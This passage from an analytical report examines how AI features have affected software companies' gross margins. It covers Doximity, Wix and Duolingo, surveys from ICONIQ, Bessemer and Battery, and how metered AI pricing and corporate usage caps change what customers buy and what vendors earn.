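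| Microsoft's office software division, June quarter 2025 to June quarter 2026 | Slight fall | Less than −1 | More use of Copilot |
| Duolingo, September quarter 2024 to September quarter 2025 | 72.9% to 72.5% | −0.4 | AI and hosting costs |

All six companies lost gross margin, but four lost two percentage points or less. Six companies are too few to give an industry average, and only Figma, Salesforce and Microsoft charge mainly by the seat. The typical fall is probably also smaller than in this group, because a company has more reason to discuss AI costs with investors when those costs have hurt its margin.

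The result also depends on the starting date. Salesforce's 81.3% gross margin is slightly higher than its margin in July 2021, before generative AI, so a five-year comparison would show no decline.

A company's current gross margin is an even poorer guide to the effect of AI features than the change in its margin. CloudZero sorts software companies into three bands for 2026 and puts those that have added AI features to a traditional product at 60 to 79%. Wix and Duolingo fall in that band, but Wix was already in it, at 70%, before it bought Base44. Figma and Salesforce are above the band even though their customers use AI heavily.

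### Doximity: more use, little more revenue

Drug companies pay Doximity to reach doctors, and health systems pay for its software. A doctor who puts a clinical question to its AI assistant, Ask, adds to the company's costs without adding a fee. Doximity (2026) reported these figures for the quarter to June:

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 145.9 | 156.6 | +7% |
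| Cost of revenue | 15.8 | 23.7 | +50% |
| **Gross profit** | **130.1** | **132.9** | **+2%** |
| **Gross margin** | **89.2%** | **84.9%** | **−4.3 points** |

Doximity's cost of revenue rose by $7.9 million, including $4.9 million more for hosting and software and $1.5 million more for amortisation. The company said in its filing that it incurred both increases to support its AI work. Together they equal 4.1% of revenue and account for nearly all of the fall in gross margin.

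The $1.5 million is amortization of software that Doximity had developed or bought, and does not include the cost of running models. About $0.9 million a quarter, for five years, comes from $18.7 million of technology acquired with a company called Pathway. The charge does not depend on how many questions doctors ask.

At Doximity, each extra dollar of revenue came with 74 cents of extra delivery cost, about three times the figure at Figma. The ratio is so high mainly because Doximity's revenue grew slowly while use grew fast. The number of doctors and other clinicians using its tools rose by 32%, which would have added some hosting cost even if each had asked no more questions than before.

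Doximity expects advertising to pay for the AI eventually. *Doximity inks partnerships with Aledade, Photon as it ramps up AI spending* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports that chief executive Jeff Tangney called 2026 an "AI investment year" and that the company expected minimal AI revenue in the financial year to March 2027. *Doximity Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that by November, 16 of the top 20 drug companies had bought advertising in Doximity's AI search, and orders had reached eight figures. The extra $6.4 million in quarterly costs is about $26 million a year, so orders near the low end of eight figures, $10 million, would not cover it.

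Doximity's adjusted gross margin was 88% in the quarter to September, compared with 92% in an earlier quarter. Edgeman describes the 92% as the previous quarter's margin, but it is probably from a year earlier, since the June accounts imply only about 87% on a similar basis. Cost of revenue rose about as fast as the number of AI prompts in the June quarter, but less than half as fast in the September quarter. Doximity credited this partly to buying computing capacity in advance and using several models.

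Doximity's operating profit fell by $20.9 million in the June quarter. A $14.9 million rise in share-based pay accounted for more than two-thirds of that fall, so AI delivery costs did not cause most of it.

### What the regulator asked, and what Doximity answered

Doximity's disclosures became more detailed after a regulator intervened. On its earnings call of 5 February 2026, managers said AI infrastructure spending had affected results and would continue to. Its adjusted gross margin had fallen from 93% to 91%, according to MarketBeat (2026).

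On 23 February the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) wrote to Doximity about that call, asking how the company would revise its filings to address, "and quantify where possible", any known trends likely to change its results materially. The request also concerned government policies that were affecting drug companies' advertising budgets, and the SEC left Doximity to decide which trends were material. It was therefore broader and weaker than the request to quantify AI infrastructure spending that CloudZero describes.

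Doximity replied to the SEC that its AI spending in the nine months to December 2025 was "not material". It also promised to explain further how AI affected cost of revenue and gross profit, starting with its annual report for the year to March 2026. The SEC closed its review on 26 March without requiring a figure.

The reply and the earnings call conflict less than they seem to, because a cost that grows only moderately can become material within two quarters. Two percentage points of margin on that quarter's revenue of $185.1 million equal $3.7 million, or about 3% of adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation. By June 2026, the increase in hosting and software costs alone equalled nearly 7% of quarterly profit on the same measure, partly because profit was smaller.

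A company can include AI costs in a general total until it judges them material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A filing without an AI figure therefore doesn't show that the cost is small. CloudZero observes that almost no company has disclosed a figure. Doximity's filing has since given the increase in its AI-related costs over a year, but not the total.

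### Wix: one unprofitable product inside a stable business

Wix's gross margin depended heavily on its product mix before AI became a significant cost. The *Earnings Release* for the last quarter of 2024 gives an adjusted gross margin of 85% on subscriptions and 32% on business services such as payments, or 70% overall. If business services had grown from 28% of revenue to 30%, the overall margin would have dropped by about a point without any spending on AI.

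In 2025 Wix bought Base44, which builds software from a written description. That November, Wix forecast an adjusted gross margin of 68 to 69% for the year and attributed that level to AI costs from Base44, according to *Wix ups full-year targets as Base44 demand accelerates and Q3 grows* (2025). The fall from 70% is approximate because the 70% figure covers one quarter, while the forecast covers the full year.

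Base44 could have caused the drop in Wix's gross margin even if it was a very small part of the business. If the rest of Wix kept a 70% margin and Base44 earned nothing after delivery costs, Base44 would need to supply just 1.4 to 2.9% of revenue to lower the company's margin by one or two points. The website plans seem to have been unaffected. In May 2026, Wix's chief financial officer, quoted by CloudZero, said the margin on subscriptions "was stable as AI costs remained minimal", presumably excluding Base44.

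Wix told investors in August 2026 that Base44's gross margin had been roughly 0% at the start of the year and would reach about 60% in the second half. According to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *Wix.com Ltd. (WIX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), the margin was improving because Wix was moving requests to its own model, Base 1, and cutting other AI costs for both free and paying users. If Base44 made up a tenth of Wix's revenue and the rest of the business stayed at 70%, that improvement would raise Wix's overall gross margin from 63% to 69%.

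The 60% was a forecast when Wix announced it. Ynet's *Wix beats expectations as AI platform Base44 drives 15% revenue growth* (2026) reports that Wix also expected a higher margin for the company as a whole. Chief financial officer Lior Shemesh set a higher goal for Base44 in a statement from Wix (2025), saying it should eventually earn margins similar to those of the core business.

### Duolingo: a fall that did not arrive

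Duolingo has had one of the smallest changes in gross margin. It fell by about 0.4 points to 72.5% in the quarter to September 2025, which Fintool (2025) attributes to higher generative AI and hosting costs. At the time, Duolingo sold AI conversation practice in Max, its most expensive plan, which 9% of subscribers had. Managers said that AI costs kept falling and that Max's price covered them, according to StatementDog's *Duolingo Inc (DUOL) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

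For the quarter to June 2026, Duolingo expected a gross margin of about 71% but reported 72.6%, a difference that Pulse 2.0 (2026) attributes to lower AI costs. The company's profit figures imply revenue of about $298 million, so the difference amounted to nearly $5 million in gross profit.

Duolingo achieved this while giving its AI conversation feature, Video Call, to most new subscribers on Super, a cheaper plan than Max. Existing Super subscribers were to get it later in 2026. The margin could still fall once they start using it, because they would add to AI costs without paying for Max.

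### How a cost line hides AI

None of these companies reports a separate line for the cost of running AI. Doximity's cost of revenue combines model use with hosting, customer support staff, editorial work and amortisation. It also includes $1.3 million a quarter for a warrant, a right to buy shares, that Doximity gave to U.S. News as part of a commercial agreement. That charge is due to end in early 2028, which will raise the gross margin by about 0.8 percentage points at current revenue. An outsider looking only at the margin could easily attribute the rise, mistakenly, to cheaper models.

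Doximity also reports inference costs under both cost of revenue and research and development. Hosting and software costs in research and development rose by $1.1 million in the June quarter. If the whole increase came from answering doctors' questions, moving it to cost of revenue would lower the gross margin from 84.9% to 84.2%. Some of it probably belongs in research and development, but the filing does not give enough detail to divide it.

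Savings elsewhere can cancel an AI cost. Suppose a company with $100 million of revenue spends $20 million on delivery. It then spends $3 million a year on AI, cuts $2 million from support and $1 million from hosting, and reports the same 80% gross margin as before. If AI agents made the support savings possible, 80% is a fair measure of AI's combined effect. But if the company would have made those savings anyway, AI has lowered its gross margin by three points without outsiders being able to tell.

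Margins are also harder to compare because companies classify AI costs differently. Wix apparently counts some of the cost of free users' AI use in Base44's gross margin, since it said that lower costs for those users had improved the margin. Cursor counts part of its computing costs as marketing. Base44's 0% margin and Cursor's slightly positive one therefore don't show which product cost less to run.

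Adjusted figures also make margins harder to compare across companies. Doximity's gross margin for June was 84.9% under standard accounting rules, but about 87% excluding share-based pay. Comparing the first figure with another company's adjusted margin would create a difference of about two points from accounting alone. The change in one company's margin, measured the same way at both dates, is usually safer evidence than a ranking of companies.

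### What the surveys measured

Company accounts rarely report AI separately, but surveys can include questions about it. Most of the figures in circulation come from the investment firms ICONIQ, Bessemer Venture Partners and Battery Ventures, and from Benchmarkit, which publishes performance data on software companies.

ICONIQ surveyed about 300 software executives in early 2026. They expected gross margins on AI products to average 52% that year, up from 41% in 2024, according to Standard Ledger's *You Built AI Into Your SaaS Product. Now Who Pays for It?* ICONIQ's July report put the margin at 45% for 2025 and projected 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027.

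Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* (February 2026) puts gross margins at 50 to 60% for AI companies and 80 to 90% for software as a service. It draws on the firm's work with "dozens of AI teams", not on a survey. In 2025, Bessemer divided AI start-ups into "Supernovas", which grew fastest, and steadier "Shooting Stars". SaaStr reports average gross margins of about 25% for Supernovas and about 60% for Shooting Stars, and many Supernovas lost money delivering their products.

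Battery Ventures was gloomier. Development Corporate's *Enterprise AI Adoption in 2025* cites its December 2025 estimate of 0 to 30% for AI applications.

| Source and date | Who or what it covers | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bessemer, 2025 | Fastest-growing AI start-ups | About 25% on average |
| Bessemer, 2025 | Steadier AI start-ups | About 60% on average |
| Battery Ventures, December 2025 | AI applications | 0–30% |
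| Bessemer, February 2026 | AI companies it has seen | 50–60% |
| ICONIQ, July 2026 | AI products | 45% in 2025, 53% projected for 2026 |
| Benchmarkit, 2026 | Software and AI-native companies | Median above 80% for software |

Battery's range lies entirely below the one Bessemer gave two months later, so the two firms almost certainly described different companies. The choice of start-ups greatly affects the average margin. An equal mix of Bessemer's two groups would average 42.5%, close to ICONIQ's figure for 2025, while the average for a sample made up mostly of Supernovas would fall within Battery's range.

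By contrast, Benchmarkit found that the median software gross margin had stayed above 80% and roughly stable for four years. CloudZero quotes its conclusion that AI costs "have not yet compressed software margin at the median". The measure covers software revenue, so it may leave out low-margin consulting, which lowers Salesforce's overall gross margin by several points.

### The 84% figure

Development Corporate reports that AI infrastructure costs reduced gross margin by 6% or more at 84% of companies adding AI. This is the hardest survey result to check, because Development Corporate attributes it to "2025 industry data" without naming the survey, the sample or the question.

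The wording doesn't make clear whether an 80% margin falls by 6%, to 75.2%, or by six percentage points, to 74%. People who repeat the figure generally mean six points.

If 84% of these companies did lose at least six points overall, the median company did too. That conflicts with the accounts above, in which only Figma lost that much. It also fits poorly with a stable industry median, unless few of Benchmarkit's companies had added AI.

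The survey and accounting figures are easier to reconcile if respondents reported what AI had cost them before any offsetting gains. A company could correctly report that AI had lowered its margin by six points even if higher prices and cheaper hosting had made up most of the loss. Its accounts would include those gains, but its answers to a survey about AI costs alone would not.

### A product's margin and a company's margin

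Most of the gap between ICONIQ's 53% and Benchmarkit's 80% disappears once each is attached to the right thing. ICONIQ asked about AI products, and a software company usually sells much else. Its overall margin is an average weighted by revenue:

Company margin = (AI share of revenue × AI margin) + (other share of revenue × other margin)

If AI products earn 53% and everything else earns 81%, the result depends mostly on how much AI the company sells:

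| AI products' share of revenue | Company gross margin |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81.0% |
| 5% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 78.2% |
| 25% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 67.0% |

An established company that earns 5% of its revenue from AI loses less than 1.5 percentage points of gross margin. An AI-native company has no older product to raise its average, so the 53% margin applies to the whole business. If AI grows to a quarter of revenue at the typical established company, Benchmarkit's median should start to fall, unless the margin on AI has improved by then.

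Many companies don't sell AI separately, and for them a "product margin" depends on a bookkeeping choice. Suppose a $30 seat costs $6 to deliver and another $3 for AI. The company has to decide how much of the $30 customers pay for the AI:

| Revenue assigned to AI | AI margin | Margin on the rest | Whole seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 40% | 76% | 70% |
| $10 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| $15 | 80% | 60% | 70% |

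Executives at three identical companies could honestly report AI margins of 40%, 70% and 80%. Only the 70% figure, which is the margin on the whole seat, doesn't depend on how they divide the seat's price.

A median also does not reflect some declines in margin. If five companies have gross margins of 70%, 76%, 82%, 85% and 88%, and the lowest two each lose ten points, the average falls from 80.2% to 76.2% but the median stays at 82%. Declines among high-margin companies can also leave the median unchanged. Figma and Doximity both still have gross margins above 80%, so their declines might not move an industry median.

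### Who answers, and who asks

ICONIQ's and Bessemer's figures come largely from companies that build AI products or from investors who back them, so they are of little use for estimating margins on, for example, an accounting program with one AI summary button. The average margin in a sample of AI companies can also rise without any company's margin improving. Suppose ten AI products have an average gross margin of 41%, and two of them are at −20%. If those two close before the next survey, the average rises to 56%, even though the other eight products' costs and prices have not changed.

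Closures may not explain all of ICONIQ's rise from 41% to 45%. Two-thirds of the companies in its July report said the economics of each query had improved, and credited cheaper inference, better choice of model and growing revenue. The changes at Base44 are similar. But the 53% and 59% were expectations, and executives have an interest in telling an investment firm that their margins will rise.

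Cheaper queries may not lower the total bill either. In ICONIQ's 2026 data, inference made up 20% of an AI product's costs before launch and 23% afterwards, while staff's share fell from 32% to 26%. These are shares of all spending on the product, including development, so subtracting 23% from revenue would not give the gross margin.

Several of the companies that circulate these figures sell products or services meant to address the problem. CloudZero sells cost tracking, and Standard Ledger sells finance services to start-ups that need help with pricing. Investment firms, by contrast, want other investors to accept AI companies with lower margins. CloudZero deserves some credit for reporting Benchmarkit's result, which weakens the case for CloudZero's product.

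### Twelve to 17 points

Standard Ledger also claims that adding AI features typically lowers gross margin at established software firms by 12 to 17 points, but it cites no survey, filing or company for this range. Articles about software pricing often repeat the range.

Standard Ledger's example doesn't fit the range of 12 to 17 points. It starts with an $80 seat at an 80% margin, which costs $16 to deliver, then adds about $15 of AI costs and puts the new margin at roughly 65%. But the total cost would be about $31, which leaves a margin of about 61%, a fall of almost 19 points. A loss of 12 to 17 points on an $80 seat corresponds to AI costs of $9.60 to $13.60.

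None of the established companies with known figures has lost 12 points of gross margin. Figma lost 9.5 and Notion about ten, but both started with unusually high margins and had given customers a lot of AI. A fall of 12 to 17 points is still possible. The hypothetical vendor in an earlier section lost 19.5 when 5% of its users ran agents heavily under a flat fee. But a company can limit such use or charge for it, as most vendors in this report did, and the evidence so far doesn't show that a fall in this range is typical.

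### Whether gross margin is the right measure

Some investors think the comparison is out of date. According to CloudZero, Bessemer advises AI founders to "focus less on legacy benchmarks" such as higher gross margins, and more on whether each unit of work earns enough to justify the computing it uses. Talia Goldberg, an investor at Bessemer, argues that computing has replaced customer acquisition cost (CAC) as the main constraint, and calls the cost of goods sold "the new CAC".

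An AI company with a lower gross margin could then be just as profitable. Suppose it needs less advertising because customers can see at once what the product does:

| $ million | Older software firm | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | 20 | 45 |
| **Gross profit** | **80** | **55** |
| Sales and marketing | 40 | 15 |
| **Left after delivery and sales** | **40** | **40** |

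The older firm's gross margin is 25 points higher, yet both firms have $40 million left for research, administration and profit. Share prices in late 2025 suggest that investors were willing to overlook low gross margins. According to Development Corporate, Battery found that listed software companies with a convincing AI business were worth 18.6 times their expected revenue for the next year, while older ones were worth at most about 6 times. Those valuations also depend on expected growth, so they don't prove that low margins are harmless.

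When growth ends, a company can stop advertising and keep most of its customers for a while, but it can't stop paying for inference without switching off what they bought. If both firms in the table stop expanding and cut sales and marketing by three-quarters, the older one has $70 million left and the AI company about $51 million. SaaStr gives a more extreme example, in which two companies each have $10 million in annual revenue, but one spends $2 million on computing and the other $15 million. An investor who values both at 20 times revenue would pay $200 million for either.

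CloudZero argues that a lower gross margin also hurts a company on the Rule of 40, under which the growth rate and profit margin should add up to at least 40. It says a company growing by 25% scores better with an 80% gross margin than with 67%, even if its free cash flow is the same. That is wrong if the profit margin is based on free cash flow, as many investors calculate it, because the two scores would be identical. Gross margin affects what the company could earn later, which the rule doesn't measure.

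Analysts could answer more of these questions with costs per customer or per feature, which CloudZero says investors now ask for before buying into a company. Outsiders rarely get these figures, but they can usually get gross profit in dollars, which distinguishes companies that look alike in percentage terms. In the year to the June 2026 quarter, gross margins at Figma and Doximity fell by similar amounts, but gross profit rose by 40% at Figma and by 2% at Doximity.

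## How metered AI prices change what customers buy and what vendors earn

Gross profit in dollars depends on how much customers buy and on what each request costs the vendor. Customers behave differently once they pay by usage. Most AI products with public prices now limit usage or charge for it, but only a minority charge by usage alone.

### How common each price is

Gupta recorded the pricing of 75 products in mid-September 2026. Of these, 52 came from the magazine Forbes' list of 50 leading AI companies, 14 were cloud platforms that sell AI services, and nine were products chosen for their unusual pricing, which Gupta left out of all percentages. The 29 AI-native products with public prices divided as follows:

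| Main form of price | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage quota | 16 | 55% |
| Pure metering | 7 | 24% |
| Prepaid credits | 2 | 7% |
| Seat plus a charge for extra use | 2 | 7% |
| Flat fee per seat | 1 | 3% |
| Outcome-based | 1 | 3% |

The 55% depends on some judgement calls. Nine products in the dataset fit two categories, and the share ranges from 45% to 61% depending on where they are placed. The second coder agreed with Gupta on 8 of 11 products, which gives a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three disagreements were about which charge was the main one in products that combine several kinds, such as Notion.

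A bigger problem is that the other 23 AI-native products publish no prices, and 12 of those ask buyers to book a demo or contact a salesperson. The share of all 52 products that use quotas could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 23 do, to 75%, if all of them do. Large customers also negotiate terms that no public page shows. Some details may be out of date too, because Gupta still describes GitHub Copilot as selling premium requests, which GitHub had replaced with credits for most customers in June.

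Like Gupta, Bain finds that established firms have mostly added usage charges to per-seat prices. It also reports that about four in five vendors introducing AI prices sell capacity, a fixed allowance that customers pay for whether or not they use it. Vendors often call this usage-based pricing, but they earn money on unused credits much as they used to on unused seats. Some vendors let customers keep what they don't use. HeyGen, which makes AI videos, carries unused credits into the next month, while the image generator Midjourney doesn't do so for its fastest service.

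### The logic of a fixed fee plus a meter

Economists call a fixed fee combined with a charge per unit a two-part tariff:

Bill = fixed fee + (price per unit × units used)

A flat fee sets the price per unit to zero, and pure metering sets the fixed fee to zero.

Suppose a question costs the vendor 2.5 cents to answer. If questions are free, an employee will ask one worth only a cent to the company. If each question is priced at 10 cents, the employee will skip one worth six cents. A price of 2.5 cents avoids both kinds of waste, and the vendor can take its profit from the fixed fee.

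Setting that fee is harder when customers differ and the vendor can't see what their work is worth. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, summarises a theory by Alex Smolin and two co-authors. In this theory, the vendor offers several plans, and customers' choices reveal how much they expect to use. Depending on the market, the most profitable plan may be a wallet of credits, a monthly minimum in exchange for cheaper tokens, or a two-part tariff. Heavy users pay more in total under such menus, but often less per token.

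The theory relies on customers choosing the plan that fits their expected use. Studies of telephone and internet pricing show that many people don't.

### Paying extra for a flat fee

Economists have studied this choice since at least the 1980s, when Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, modelled how households chose between flat-rate and measured calling. Skiera and Lambrecht (2005), in *Flat-Rate versus Pay-per-Use Pricing*, later examined the bills of 10,882 customers of a German internet provider. The customers had chosen among a plan with a small data allowance, a dearer one with a larger allowance, and a flat rate. Over three months, many would have paid less on another plan:

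| Plan chosen | Would have paid less on a smaller plan | Would have paid less on a larger plan |
|---|---|---|
| Small allowance | not possible | 6% |
| Larger allowance | 48% | 9% |
| Flat rate | 28% | not possible |

Customers on too large a plan paid about twice as much, on average, as they would have on the cheapest one. Skiera and Lambrecht surveyed customers and linked this choice to wanting protection from a varying bill and to overestimating usage in the busiest month. They also found weaker evidence that people enjoy a service less when they are charged by use. The effort of comparing plans made no clear difference.

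Not all customers prefer flat rates. In one of the earlier telephone studies that Skiera and Lambrecht list, more than 60% of customers who paid per call would have saved money on a flat rate. These customers were also all households. A company has staff who can compare prices, but it has a fixed budget too, and may value a predictable bill even more than a household does. Salesforce's return to licences is consistent with companies wanting predictable bills.

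The German study also estimated how these mistakes affected the provider's profit. Customers on too large a plan were no more likely to leave than others, and brought in 81 to 98% more long-term profit than they would have on the cheapest plan, depending on the discount rate. Customers on too small a plan were even more profitable at first, because they paid for so much extra use. But they cancelled far more often, so their effect on long-term profit ranged from a 13% loss to a 5% gain.

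That is a warning to software vendors that expect to make money from overage. A customer who unexpectedly exceeds the allowance may pay one large bill and leave. The episode that led Cursor to apologise and offer refunds shows how this can start. Lambrecht and Skiera (2014), in *Managing your Customer's Tariff Choice*, advise telephone companies to worry most about customers whose plans are too small.

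A vendor can't simply copy the internet provider's flat rate, though. The provider profited from light users on large plans, but a flat fee for AI also attracts customers whose computing costs the vendor more than they pay.

### What a fixed fee does to use

*The Impact of Tariff Structure on Customer Retention, Usage, and Profitability* (Iyengar, Jedidi and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which a telephone company randomly assigned 214 households to pay either by the minute only or a monthly fee plus a charge per minute. The company raised prices several times during the 13-month experiment, and households could drop the service at the end of any month.

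| | By the minute only | Monthly fee plus minutes (two groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 75 | 69 and 70 |
| Monthly fee, first month to last | None | $10 to $35 |
| Price per minute, first month to last | $0.10 to $0.60 | $0.10 throughout, or $0.10 to $0.60 |
| Dropped the service | 25% | 41% and 46% |

The groups also faced different price levels, so the difference in dropouts doesn't isolate the effect of the fee. Iyengar and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two effects and estimated that the monthly fee lowered yearly retention by 10.5% and use by 38.7% compared with paying by the minute. Charging both a monthly fee and a per-minute price was still the most profitable option. But a company that ignored customers' dislike of the fee would set it too high and the per-minute price too low, losing 11% of its profit.

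This suggests that adding a meter to a software vendor's existing seat fee could discourage use more than the meter's price alone would imply. An allowance has the opposite effect. Ascarza, Lambrecht and Vilcassim explain that customers treat units inside an allowance as free, and people value free things more than the saving justifies. When the internet provider AOL replaced hourly charges with flat rates in the 1990s, use rose far more than the company had forecast. A software vendor could similarly underestimate the cost of an allowance if it bases its estimate on customers' use under a meter.

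### Budgets and caps in 2026

Many companies encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible in 2025 but began to limit its use in 2026. The Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’* attributes the limits to the spread of agents and to suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI moving some services from flat subscriptions to token billing.

The two causes are hard to separate because they arrived together, but one company's bill shows the effect of metered pricing on its own. Pylon, which makes customer-support software, was paying Anthropic about $400,000 a year on a plan that included usage. Murphy (2026) reports in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won't* that the bill was on track to reach $1.4 million when Pylon passed 150 seats. Pylon's use had not surged, but Anthropic charges larger customers separately for tokens. Pylon responded by setting spending limits and requiring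 approval to exceed them.

The threshold also gives a growing company a reason to buy fewer seats. The 151st seat would have cost Pylon about $1 million a year, so sharing 150 seats could have been worthwhile even if it was very inconvenient.

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within months. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported. Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer who used two such tools could still spend $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers. At metered prices, his own use would cost about $1,000 a month at Anthropic and the same at OpenAI, but he paid each company $100 a month for an individual plan. Large companies can't buy those plans, so they pay metered prices for similar work.

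Other limits vary widely. Apple cut the daily AI allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October, which still permits $4,000 of use in 20 working days, according to Blake's *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (2026). Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also introduced caps and that Amazon dropped a leaderboard ranking staff by use. Leaked documents in 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* show that employers asked staff to choose less powerful models, and that at least one employer's AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

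Some buyers have changed what they use rather than how much. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending requests to cheaper models, and wants open-source models to handle 60 to 70% of its work, up from 40%. Uber improved its caching, changed its default model and showed engineers what they were spending. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that, according to Uber's technology chief, the cost per token fell while four times as many employees used the most advanced tools, and costs did not rise as adoption grew. That could be true of the total bill only if average spending per user fell by at least 75%, and Uber gave no total.

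Customers in these accounts less often replace a supplier with something built in-house. Microsoft reportedly cancelled most of its direct licences for Anthropic's Claude Code in the spring and moved staff to a version of GitHub Copilot (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft scales back AI tool access as usage costs rise*, 2026). But Microsoft already owned a competing product, unlike most software buyers.

There is also little sign so far that buyers are cutting ordinary software seats to pay for AI. Microsoft and Figma were still adding seats in mid-2026. Buyers who can't predict how much AI they will use have good reason to sign shorter contracts, but these companies don't publish the contract lengths that would show whether buyers are doing so.

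### What purchases show, and what surveys show

News reports tend to focus on companies with very large AI bills. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Ramp AI Index figure of about $7,500 per employee per month, which describes only the heaviest adopters. Broader purchase records show less extreme spending.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied business use of AI models through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. They estimated a price elasticity of demand just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and leaves spending almost unchanged. The estimate comes from day-to-day price differences between companies selling the same model. Some of the response is therefore customers switching sellers, and total use probably responds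 less to price.

With an elasticity near one, a vendor that meters use would earn more gross profit by raising its price. Suppose it sells 100 units at $1 each, and each unit costs 70 cents in computing. If it raises the price to $1.10 and sells 91 units, revenue stays at about $100 but gross profit rises from $30 to about $36. The estimate is preliminary, however, and covers developers' short-run purchases of models. Customers of a finished software product might hardly react for a few weeks and then leave at renewal.

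*State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, describes overall demand as insensitive to price. Businesses with critical tasks keep paying for expensive models, while hobbyists and routine development work move to cheap ones. Because both studies draw on OpenRouter, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets.

Switching was also limited in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. AT&T's approach may therefore be unusual, or buyers may have begun switching more since metering spread in 2026.

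AI bills grew because use grew faster than prices fell. Bain estimates that the cost per token halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed rose 4.5-fold, which would multiply spending by about 2.25.

Surveys mostly record how companies intend to charge, which can differ from the prices they publish. In Simon-Kucher's *The illusion of precision*, 45% of software companies planned to use at least two pricing measures for their AI products. In a survey of 148 founders that Gupta cites, 24% mentioned outcome-based pricing, but only one of the 29 public price lists used it as the main price. Founders may have been describing private contracts or a small part of their pricing.

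### When a sale becomes revenue

A vendor normally records revenue as it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. For a yearly seat subscription, it records equal amounts each month. For prepaid credits that are valid all year, the amount recorded each month depends on when the customer uses the credits and how many are never used.

Suppose a customer buys $12,000 of AI credits in January. It uses $2,400 of them in the first half of the year and $7,200 in the second, and the remaining $2,400 expire in December. Computing costs the vendor 50 cents for each dollar of credits used.

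| Form of price | Revenue, first half | Revenue, second half | Gross margin, first half | Gross margin, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats with unlimited AI | $6,000 | $6,000 | 80% | 40% |
| Prepaid credits, vendor can estimate the unused share | $3,000 | $9,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Prepaid credits, vendor can't estimate it | $2,400 | $9,600 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Pure metering, billed monthly | $2,400 | $7,200 | 50% | 50% |

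Per-seat pricing keeps revenue steady, but the margin halves as use grows. Under metered pricing, the margin stays steady and revenue triples from the first half of the year to the second, though the vendor earns nothing on unused credits and receives no cash in advance. If a vendor sells prepaid credits and can estimate how many will expire, it records the income from those credits over the year in proportion to use. Otherwise it has to wait until they expire, which makes the last months of the year look better.

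A subscription with credits that expire every month is more like a per-seat subscription, because the vendor can usually record the fee evenly over time. This is part of the appeal of the capacity pricing Bain describes. Vendors get committed revenue, and customers' finance departments can approve a fixed sum more easily than an open-ended one.

Usage-based pricing also makes "annual recurring revenue" less reliable. If the customer above spent $1,200 in December on a metered plan, multiplying by 12 would give $14,400 a year, 50% more than it actually spent. Multiplying by 12 made more sense for seats because customers had usually committed to keeping them for the year.

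### Growth and forecasts

Usage charges let revenue grow between renewals without another sale, but they also let it fall. Apple's and Uber's limits took effect within existing budgets, whereas a company that wants fewer seats usually has to wait until its contract ends.

The uneven use described earlier increases the risk. Five of the invented vendor's 100 users account for 68% of its AI cost, so they also account for 68% of its AI revenue if it bills all AI use at the same markup. If an employer's cap halved those five users' AI use, that revenue would fall by 34% in a month, even if the other 95 users changed nothing. By comparison, losing five seats would cut seat revenue by 5%.

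Metered pricing makes revenue harder to forecast. Figma, which sells both seats and credits, beat its own growth forecast for the third quarter of 2026 by seven percentage points, and outsiders can't tell how much of the extra growth came from usage. Consumption figures such as GitHub's don't help much, because they include use covered by promotional allowances.

### Whether usage adds to seats or replaces them

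Adding a meter to a seat doesn't guarantee extra money. A customer with a fixed budget may pay for agents by cancelling seats, particularly if the agents do the work of the people who used them. Net dollar retention, the measure investors usually look at, can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose two vendors start with $100 of seat revenue from the same customers, with an 80% gross margin on seats and 30% on usage:

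| | At the start | Usage added to seats | Usage replacing seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat revenue | $100 | $105 | $80 |
| Usage revenue | $0 | $5 | $30 |
| **Total revenue** | **$100** | **$110** | **$110** |
| **Gross profit** | **$80** | **$85.50** | **$73** |

Both vendors report net dollar retention of 110%, but gross profit rises by 7% at one and falls by 9% at the other. At these margins, a vendor needs $2.67 of usage revenue to replace the gross profit from each dollar of seat revenue it loses.

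The limited evidence so far suggests that usage charges add to seat revenue rather than replace it, since Figma's larger customers kept adding seats after credit limits began. Studies of vendors' price lists can't confirm this, because they don't show what customers later bought. GitHub's plan without Copilot seats is an exception, because it is designed to replace seat revenue with usage revenue.

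To settle the question, a vendor would have to publish seat revenue, usage revenue and the gross profit on each for the same group of customers, from before metering began until all of them had renewed. It would also need their headcounts, because a customer that lays off a tenth of its staff will probably cancel seats whatever the vendor charges for AI. Figma began enforcing credit limits on 18 March 2026, so it could use its own records to compare the seats customers added or dropped at renewals just before that date with those at renewals just after.

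## Whether cheaper models and leaner serving restore the margin

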